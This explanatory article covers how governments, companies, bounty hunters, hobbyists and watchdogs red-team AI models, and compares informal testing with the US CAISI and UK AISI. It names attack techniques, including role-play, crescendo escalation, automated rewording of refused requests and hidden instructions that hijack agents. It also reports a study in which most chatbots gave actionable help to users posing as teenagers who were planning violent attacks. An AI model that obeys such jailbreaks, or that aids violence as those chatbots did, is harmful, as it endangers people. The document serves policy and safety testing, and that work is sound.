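# Government red-teaming of AI models: formal testing and informal practice

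## What red-teaming an AI model means, and what makes it formal

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. A red-teamer might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. Company staff, contractors, academics, hobbyists and government testers all do this work. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most red-teaming is informal, meaning each group decides for itself what to attack, for how long, and whom to tell afterwards. People disagree about whether governments should make the testing regular and who should run it, especially in the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

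### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. The idea spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to look for holes in classified systems that an intruder would use. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up permanent red-team units to guard against groupthink. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

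The term "red-teaming" lost some precision when people began applying it to AI models. A security team attacking a company's network either gets in or doesn't, but what counts as breaking a language model depends on what somebody has decided the model must not do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reported that participants in its December 2024 workshop on AI testing acknowledged that there were no best practices for red-teaming.

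GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, describes several common attacks. In role-playing, the attacker asks the model to act as a character to whom the rules don't apply. In a "crescendo", the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in steps too small to look alarming on their own. Attackers can also automate the work by having one model rewrite a refused request until a version gets through.

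Official definitions of AI red-teaming don't quite agree. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa define it as third-party safety and security evaluation and treat it as ordinary software testing, which engineers have practised for four decades. Read literally, this definition excludes companies' own red teams, and it doesn't mention an adversary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) more usefully defines red-teaming as a structured adversarial exercise in which people or automated agents try to elicit harmful behaviour from a system. A definition should include the attack, whoever employs the attacker, because it separates red-teaming from benchmarks and audits.

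### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. This allows comparisons between models that red-teaming rarely allows, because red-teamers adapt their tactics to the model's answers. But a benchmark covers only what its writers thought of, and the number of tasks limits what a good score can prove.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in every hundred attempts of a certain kind. The chance that 300 independent attempts produce no dangerous help is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a clean run of 300 is decent evidence that the true rate is below one in a hundred. Testers would need about three million clean attempts for equally strong evidence that the rate is below one in a million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out the general form of this limit on what testing can show and checked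 eight evaluation suites against it. The suites were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Red-teaming partly gets around the problem, because attackers search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Kaur's bound also covers adaptive attacks, and it depends on how much more likely testers are to draw out a failure from a dangerous model than from a safe one. Finding no failures is therefore little evidence that a model is safe if the attackers were weak. CSET likewise says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none.

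In practice, red-teaming and benchmarking overlap. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the line between them blurs when automated red-teaming runs thousands of stored attacks against a model and counts the successes. The paper also cites the developer Anthropic's view of red-teaming as a qualitative first step from which testers can build quantitative tests.

An audit covers the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on non-public information. An auditor may read governance records, interview staff and check how the company protects its models from theft. Red-teaming can supply evidence for an audit but can't replace one, because a model might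 resist every attack while the company runs a more dangerous version internally that outside testers never see.

### What a tester can get at

What red-teamers learn about a model depends heavily on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the types of access, drawing on published test reports, earlier research and talks with experts.

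The lowest level of access is a public account. The tester uses the same product as everyone else, with its filters and usage limits, and so learns what an ordinary user could get out of it. The tester needs no permission and can test covertly, without the developer knowing. But the model is already on sale, so harm may occur before the tester finds the problem. The filters also make it harder to measure what the model could do without them.

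Access to an unreleased model lets testers test it before deployment, but they still only type questions and read answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that sampling answers can't efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so results depend on which tricks the testers happen to try. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps because it can show whether a poor answer reflects a real limit on the model's ability or a disguised refusal.

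The developer can also give testers a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, either by switching off the filters that screen questions and answers or by supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Testers can then estimate the most the model could do for someone who had got past every defence.

With the deepest access, testers may see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, retrain it on data they choose, or examine its internal activity as it produces an answer. Retraining can bring out abilities that no prompt had revealed. This access is risky for the developer because a leak could expose trade secrets or even help someone reconstruct the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But testers can work on site or through a controlled interface, so the developer need not hand over the weights.

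Testers' access to documents and the time they are given also matter. Access could range from an assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, to the full internal reports and attack transcripts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. In a week, testers can run the tools they already have, but they can't do much to build new ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

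All this makes a good case that red teams find more when they have more access. How much more is harder to say, because Charnock and colleagues did not give equally skilled teams different levels of access to the same model and count what each found.

### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

A model can fail to give a dangerous answer because it doesn't know the answer or because safeguards stop it. The two look much the same from a public account. CSET found that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. This confusion matters because if a developer reports only results with the safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around them.

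Testing capability means assessing uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources they have. An accurate answer provides almost no uplift if it is also in every textbook. Uplift also depends on the person. In CSET's example of a cyberattack, the benefit varies with the attacker's existing skill, how they use the model, and the network under attack. Testing the model alone provides no information about the network.

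GAO's view in December 2025 was that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. If that is right, someone can nearly always break the safeguards, and it is more informative to measure how long that took, how much skill it needed, and whether the same trick works on the next question. CSET suggests comparing the prompts needed to break successive versions of a model. It also suggests that tests of safeguards always include attacks on an unguarded version alongside the guarded one, which is the simplest way to separate how well the safeguards work from what the model can do. A weak filter calls for a better filter, whereas an alarming capability may be a reason to delay the release or restrict who can use the model.

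### What makes a test formal

None of the features of formal testing has to do with how clever the attacks are. They are arrangements around the attack:

- A mandate. A law, an order or a standing agreement makes the testing somebody's job.
- A schedule. Tests happen at known points, such as before a release or after a major update. A single exercise is a snapshot, and the model, its safeguards and the attackers' methods all change.
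- Agreed access, settled before the test begins.
- A written protocol, which fixes the threats to try, the number of attempts, what counts as success, and how to handle a finding too dangerous to circulate.
- Independence from the developer, in money as well as in name. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry.
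- Reporting to someone who can act on the result.
- A duty to fix what the testers found, and a retest to check the repair.

Informal work most often falls short on the last one. Majumdar and colleagues say that red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise" without a process for tracking findings, fixing them and verifying the fixes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise lists scoping, the handling of sensitive findings and assured repair among the protocols government red teams should have when they attack AI companies' infrastructure.

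A hypothetical model called Heron shows the difference. A month after Heron's release, forty volunteers spend a weekend attacking it through public accounts. On Sunday, a biology student uses role-play and gradually escalating requests to get laboratory advice that Heron had refused to give on Saturday. She pastes the exchange into a shared spreadsheet and emails the company, which thanks her. Nobody checks whether the advice is correct or whether a library book contains it. Three weeks later, the student's exact wording no longer works, but no one tests whether a different wording would.

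Now suppose that a public testing body has a standing order to examine every frontier model before release. Heron's developer gives the testers two versions, the one customers will get and one without safeguards, and they have 20 business days. Their protocol sets in advance which biological tasks to try, how many attempts to make, and how specialists will grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. On the sixth day a tester finds the student's route. The version without safeguards gives the same advice, which the specialists judge accurate and hard to find elsewhere, so the capability is real. The safeguards are weak, because a skilled tester gets past them in 40 minutes. The testers report to the developer and to the authority that ordered the test, and the developer repairs the filter. The testers then attack the repaired filter, get through in another language, and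 send it back to the developer.

The formal test established much more about the same weakness. But it took a month, and its protocol might have left out an odd trick that one of forty strangers would have found by chance.

Real arrangements mostly fall between these two. The weekend's organisers could easily adopt a written protocol, and a company could give them an unreleased model. A duty to repair is harder to secure because it binds the developer. Volunteers cannot impose one, and often professional testers can't either. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give outsiders non-public access usually do so under one-off contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

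The main civilian tester in the United States has only some of the features of formal testing. It is a standing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, with a mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, but it tests under voluntary agreements with developers. (A separate interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, brings in other departments.) The tester began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),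 a name Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) already used on 12 October. From here on, "CAISI" refers to this body throughout its history.

### Whether the model is the right target

Heron's formal test had every feature on the list, but Majumdar and colleagues would still object to it. They argue that AI red-teaming has shrunk from questioning a whole plan to hunting for flaws in single models, usually after the model exists. They want red teams at seven stages of a system's life, from the decision to build it, through its data, design and deployment, to its retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later, it would examine how users come to rely too much on the system, whether the monitoring catches slow deterioration, and what happens when several AI agents interact. Attacks on the model itself would remain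 one level of the work.

CSET raises a similar concern. An app built on a language model may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and attacking the model alone won't expose weaknesses in those connections. This matters more for AI agents, which act through such connections.

The critique draws on the history of red-teaming and on practice in computer security. Majumdar and colleagues don't count the harms that model-level testing has missed, and they concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. It is also sensible to start with the model, because many products run on the same few frontier models and fixing a model protects every product that runs on it. The wider programme would also require a government to have different powers. Testers can attack a model through an interface in a few weeks, but to examine the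 decisions and people around it they would need the company's records and logs, and interviews with its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose this kind of access for auditors.

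## The case for keeping red-teaming informal

Some people think governments should leave red-teaming to the groups that already do it, and protect those groups without directing them. Six kinds of tester were active in 2026. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though every row has exceptions.

| Who tests | Who chooses the targets | Usual access | Who hears of the result | Must anyone act on it? |
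|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams and invited experts | The developer | Can include unreleased models and models without safeguards | The developer, which largely decides what to publish | Only under company rules, or a law where one applies |
| Bounty hunters | The developer | A released product, occasionally a new safeguard | The developer, often under a non-disclosure agreement | No |
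| Hobbyists | Themselves or a contest organiser | Public accounts or a contest's test environment | The organiser, or whoever reads the post | No |
| Academic groups | The researchers | Public accounts and models anyone can download | Readers of the paper | No |
| Watchdogs | The watchdog | Public accounts | The press and the public | No, but bad publicity may push the developer |
| Officials acting on their own initiative | The official | Public accounts | Whomever the official tells | No |

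### Company teams and their guests

A developer's own staff are the first to red-team a model because they have access to it before anyone else. Developers also invite outsiders, on terms the company sets. OpenAI has a network of outside red-teamers chosen through an application process, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The company commissions each piece of work and decides whom to ask, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

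*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI invited closer scrutiny in September 2026. The company wants outside assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and to check whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. It says their access should let them "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions. But developers would get time to fix a finding before the assessors publish it, and could ask for redactions. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

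Companies also hire outsiders to attack their own computer systems. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use its models to look for security flaws in its systems.

### Paid bounties

A bounty is a payment to an outsider who reports a flaw. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of questions. Accepted applicants get a list of harmful biological questions and free use of a model with the same filters as the company's most advanced public model. They earn a bounty by getting the model to answer the questions in detail. Anthropic writes the questions, grades the answers at its sole discretion and requires a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may say that they took part, but they may not publish a jailbreak without the company's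 consent, even after the company has fixed it.

Bounties occasionally cover systems that the public can't use. In 2024 Anthropic let participants attack a safeguard system it had not yet deployed, for rewards of up to $15,000. Anthropic also has a form where anyone can report a universal jailbreak related to biological threats.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty on 25 March 2026, mainly for flaws in AI agents. For example, it would pay for an attack in which text planted by a stranger makes someone's agent leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks don't qualify, though the company runs occasional private campaigns on biological risk. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 50% threshold is far too high. The objection is a good one for this kind of attack, because if a thousand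 agents read a web page whose hidden text hijacks one in ten, the attacker still hijacks about a hundred. The post acknowledges that OpenAI's detailed rules leave room for less reliable attacks with serious consequences.

According to the same post, OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. This may be because OpenAI's products are mostly robust, which the post describes as the most likely explanation, because too few people know about the programme, or because the company interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. Conventional security flaws can earn far more, with a new maximum of $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

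Bounties that anyone can enter also take staff time to run. In *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, Hale (2026) describes how GitHub, a site where programmers share code, ended up with separate public and private schemes.

### Hobbyists, academics and curious officials

Hobbyists attack models for fun, reputation or prize money. Many of them gather at Arena, a contest site run by the security startup Gray Swan. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's largest competition yet opened in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, inside simulated environments where a successful attack would do no damage. The public contests use only models with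 their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Contestants in these are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements.

Academic groups have more freedom to choose their questions and to publish, but a developer can close their accounts, and someone halfway through a study of a commercial model has no substitute for the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws.

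An official who tries a chatbot on her own initiative has the same access as any other customer and no more power over the developer. She can warn a minister or write to the company, which may ignore her. Governments have also held one-off exercises, and CAISI has backed a public competition, but neither gave officials an ongoing testing role.

### The watchdogs' study of violent attacks

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings and stabbings,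 political assassinations, the killing of a healthcare executive, and bombings, according to Hart's *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*.

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test in which researchers used an imaginary teenager. He first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. The researchers also planted hints such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas. An attentive listener would have been worried by the time he asked about targets and weapons.

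Together, the ten chatbots gave what the study called "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Without Claude, the average falls to about 5%, assuming each chatbot gave the same number of responses. Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases.

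OpenAI and Google objected, in effect, that the results were out of date, since both companies had introduced new models after the testing. Meta said it had fixed the problem but didn't specify how. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said that conversations with its characters are fictional.

The percentages also need some care because they measure how willingly the chatbots helped, not uplift. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still eyebrow-raising. One example of help was a map of a high school campus, which a teenager might have found on the school's website. But a chatbot that supplies the map after so many warning signs has still failed in some way. People planning real attacks do consult chatbots. Security Management cites the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion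 in Las Vegas, who had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives.

The study shows the strengths of informal testing. The researchers needed no permission, compared rival products side by side, and got several companies to announce improvements. PBS reported on an earlier CCDH study that used a similar method, in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 responses as dangerous. However, Meta had no obligation to describe its fix or let CCDH check it.

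### The argument for leaving it alone

The best reason to keep testing informal is probably the variety of people who take part. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom few agencies would have thought to recruit. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". This variety matters because, according to CSET, whoever organises an exercise is predicting what a model will do to the world, and that prediction determines whom they recruit and what they test. Thousands of unconnected strangers have different blind spots, so some could catch problems that a single official tester would miss.

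One argument for informal red-teaming is speed, because models change quickly. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that AI systems are "deploying a lot faster" than governance or legal frameworks can keep up with. Hobbyists can start testing a model on the day it is released. In Arena's first competition, in September 2024, they usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, so that figure doesn't show how long an attack takes now. Not all informal testers are quick, since some of CCDH's results described models that their makers had already replaced.

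Informal testing costs the public little because developers, charities and universities pay for it. Bounties are also cheap for developers, who pay only for successful attacks, although someone still has to read the reports. This makes bounties useful for finding surprises but a poor way to get thorough coverage, because testers have no reason to write up attacks that didn't work.

A university or a watchdog can keep red-teaming models even if politicians lose interest and an official programme shrinks. CSET noted in 2025 that a new US administration had made innovation a higher priority than a safety-focused approach. Some companies want independence from government too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would leave the developers in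 charge of the standards for their own products.

Another fear is that official testing will become licensing, even if no law calls it that. If an agency tests every new model and no developer dares to release one before the agency responds, a slow response delays the product. An official who dislikes the political slant of a model's answers can also obstruct its release without banning it. Large companies can afford to wait, but a small one may run out of money. The danger is real, but it comes from the power to hold up a release. An agency that can only test models and publish the results can do less of this damage, though companies may still hesitate to ignore it.

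Legal duties on developers can also make independent testing harder. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten measures, four of them already law, from seven US states. None of the measures regulates or protects security researchers. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for good-faith hackers, worries that developers with a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests that merely look suspicious. It calls this an inference and concedes that developers refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. It is mainly concerned about people who use AI to test other systems, but similar refusals could also hinder people testing the AI itself.

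Few of these people argue that governments should do no testing at all. Klyman and colleagues, who wrote their proposal for a programme that supplies ideas to the US government, mainly want protection for independent research. They write that "without independent research, we do not know" whether today's systems are safe, a view that is compatible with wanting an official tester.

### Protection for testers and a shared channel

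They favour a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers voluntarily make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they follow established practice for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop developers from closing researchers' accounts. The legal safe harbour resembles one that Alex Abdo and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, had proposed for research on social media platforms.

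Whether a researcher is protected then depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, so developers want to make that decision themselves. But a researcher whose findings embarrass a company can't rely on a promise that only the company can interpret. The 2024 proposal therefore says that good faith should not be "at the sole discretion" of the developer, and criticises Meta and Anthropic for defining it that way.

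Researchers who look for ordinary security flaws already have some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges against good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Cohen told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", such as work on a model's unexpected behaviour. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour to fill the gap. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and support them if a third party pursues a claim. The safe harbour covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls.

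HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the new terms. The developers' own policies are narrower:

- Anthropic. The disclosure policy that Anthropic (2026) kept on HackerOne until May 2026 promised no legal action against researchers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination". It covered the company's websites and other systems, and excluded red-teaming of its models. The listing showed that Anthropic had adopted HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research, but the entry for the AI version was blank. Anthropic then moved its reports to a new bounty programme.
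- OpenAI. OpenAI welcomes hackers who look in good faith for security flaws, and pays for the agent failures that its safety bounty covers.
- IBM. The policy that IBM (2025) issued protects good-faith testing for security flaws.

These policies are much more useful to someone who finds a security flaw in a company's website than to someone who wants to show that a chatbot will help a distressed teenager plan an attack.

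The other half of the reform is a common channel for reporting flaws. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, another bounty company, calls for shared reporting infrastructure and coordinated disclosure in *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*. A common channel would help because a trick that works on one company's model may work on another's. In its old policy, Anthropic told anyone who found such a flaw to report it to each company separately. Its model bounty is stricter, since a participant who discovers that a winning jailbreak also defeats a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent to tell the competitor.

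Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a written policy that comes closer to what Ellis wants. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, Transluce will generally tell the developer first about a serious security flaw, and will usually publish within 60 days. If the flaw may affect other companies' systems, Transluce may tell those companies too. It decides case by case whether to give notice of behavioural flaws such as manipulation or flattery, since publicity may help customers choose a safer product. Developers who don't offer researchers a safe harbour may get no advance notice, which gives them a reason to offer one, but only if Transluce is likely to find something they would want to hear about early.

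### What informal testing still leaves out

A good safe harbour would remove much of the fear of bans and lawsuits, and would probably bring in more testers. It wouldn't give them access to unreleased models, so real teenagers could still ask a chatbot CCDH's questions before CCDH did. Testers get deeper access, like that of Gray Swan's private contests and OpenAI's assessors, only if the developer invites them.

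Most informal testers also lack classified information about threats. A volunteer who persuades a model to explain one step in growing a pathogen may not know whether that step is the difficult one. Government scientists with classified information might know, but they can't freely share their questions with outsiders. Anthropic's bounty partly solves this problem by giving testers its own list of questions, but the list can be only as good as the company's understanding of the threat.

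Coverage is uneven because testers go where the prizes, the headlines or their own interests lead. Bounties pay mostly for hijacked agents and biological jailbreaks. Fredrikson told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing testers has shrunk, and that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but only because Gray Swan worked to keep people interested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with diverse outside testing and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for their safety practices overall. Those grades don't measure how much testing each company's models receive, but they give little reason to expect every company to invite the same scrutiny.

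A safe harbour also wouldn't oblige developers to fix what testers find. In its old disclosure policy, Anthropic promised to acknowledge a report within three business days and to repair a confirmed flaw as far as feasible, but the promise didn't cover red-teaming of its models. To get model behaviour fixed, testers mostly rely on the developer's conscience or on publicity. Publicity works best on companies with a famous product and a reputation to protect, and testers can't use it when a finding is too dangerous to publish. Six US companies have signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

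## The case for a civilian testing institute

Many people who find informal testing inadequate want a standing government body of scientists rather than a regulator. It would sit outside the military and the intelligence agencies and test frontier models regularly under agreements with the developers, but it couldn't order anyone to fix the problems it found. Volunteers rarely get unreleased models or classified information about threats, and a government institute could have both. In return for early access, a developer would get testing by skilled attackers, advice from government experts on weapons and hacking, and a promise of discretion.

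### Who supports the idea

CAISI is the American attempt at such a body, and it has support in both parties. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's author, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, had co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, and MeriTalk traces the plan to its recommendations. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, thought CAISI should perhaps get even more money than proposed amendments would have given it. In the Senate, two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, have their own bill.

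Some think tanks take a similar view. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for science-based policy, hopes "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" will run such work, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the United States shouldn't rely on "institutional faith" in what AI produces when it could have verifiable evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wants the country to be able to do what UK AISI does, as Bullock told the news site Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

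OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer has reason to like a tester with no power over it, so the endorsement is weak evidence that the tests are good. It does suggest that developers find the tests tolerable, which is necessary for a voluntary system to work.

### Why it should be one lasting body

The main argument for a permanent institute is that it can have a virologist on staff and testing software written before a new model arrives. Testers who get only a week with the model don't have time to arrange either. The institute can also give each new model the same tasks it gave the last one, to see whether the new model is better at, say, breaking into a network. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, made the same point in more general terms in May 2026, when he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

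Developers' trust also takes time to build. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy) reports that Anthropic gave CAISI detailed documentation on its models' known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. An attacker who obtained those documents could use them as a guide to breaking Anthropic's safeguards. A company would hesitate to give them to a new office that might soon close, and would hesitate even more to give copies to five departments.

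One reason to make the testing body civilian is that companies quarrel with the security services. In March 2026 the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a security risk, and federal judges backed the decision the following month, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic's partnership with CAISI was still "ongoing" in May, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. If the Pentagon had been the only tester, the government might have lost access to Anthropic's unreleased models during the dispute. But cooperating with CAISI didn't protect Anthropic from another department.

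The argument that experience makes the difference is stronger than the evidence for it. Nobody has given the same model to an old institute and a new one and compared the results. The British institute has by most accounts achieved more than CAISI, though they are the same age. It has much more money and closer ties to the rest of its government, so years of practice can't be the whole explanation.

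### The five agreements

In 2023 several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to let independent experts check their models for biological and cybersecurity risks. In August 2024 the new institute announced its first agreements, which covered research and testing with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the renegotiated terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't give the new wording. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements and gave no explanation, Transformer reported.

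The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and carry out related research. They are also meant to give the government a clear picture of how American AI compares with foreign AI, a purpose that has little to do with safety. CAISI is now the companies' main government contact for testing commercial AI.

The companies described their contributions differently. Google DeepMind said it would provide its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft described building shared datasets and procedures with government scientists, but didn't name a model. xAI didn't respond to Reuters reporters Rozen and Godoy. The five developers with agreements may therefore not all face the same test.

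### A test from beginning to end

Suppose that the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, has signed one of these agreements and is preparing a successor.

The process starts when a developer tells CAISI that it plans to release a new model. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum notice, so the developer could give the testers two months or two days. CAISI can't make the developer postpone the release, although other parts of the government have found ways to do so.

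The developer then provides access, and may hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards reduced or removed. NIST says developers "frequently" do this, but the choice is theirs. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is useful because a good question about a weapon can reveal what the government knows about that weapon, so it would be unsafe to enter on an ordinary company server.

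CAISI has the most control over the testing itself. Its staff choose what to try, and evaluators from elsewhere in the government may join them or give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The staff focus on what CAISI calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure, help with chemical or biological weapons, and tampering with the data used to train American models. A chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to plan a shooting mostly falls outside this list. In June Valerie Foushee, a member of the House science committee, proposed an amendment to add child safety assessments to CAISI's duties, then withdrew it.

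The testers tell the developer privately what they found, and the government learns about the model too. CAISI also published some of its assessments until the administration stopped it in June 2026.

The developer decides what to do about the findings. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Anthropic said it had patched the weaknesses CAISI reported. But the developer of Heron's successor could conclude that a fix would take too long or make the product too cautious, and release the product anyway.

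If the developer does repair the model, someone should attack it again. NIST's announcement doesn't mention retesting. In practice, CAISI's staff could repeat an attack whenever the developer gave them access to the new version, but the developer has no duty to wait for the result.

The agreements provide for further assessment after release. This is the only stage at which CAISI can test a model without the developer's cooperation, because it can buy an account like anyone else. It also doesn't need an agreement to test models whose weights are public, and has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

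By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released. That is a respectable number for a small office. But the total covers several kinds of work, so readers can't tell from it how many models CAISI tested before release, or how often a developer delayed or changed anything as a result.

### Britain's version

UK AISI began with much the same legal status as CAISI. Ministers set it up in the government's technology department in November 2023, without an Act of Parliament. They called it the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in 2025. It researches the safety and security of AI models, working with developers and outside researchers. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, so it can't force a developer to provide a model or stop a release.

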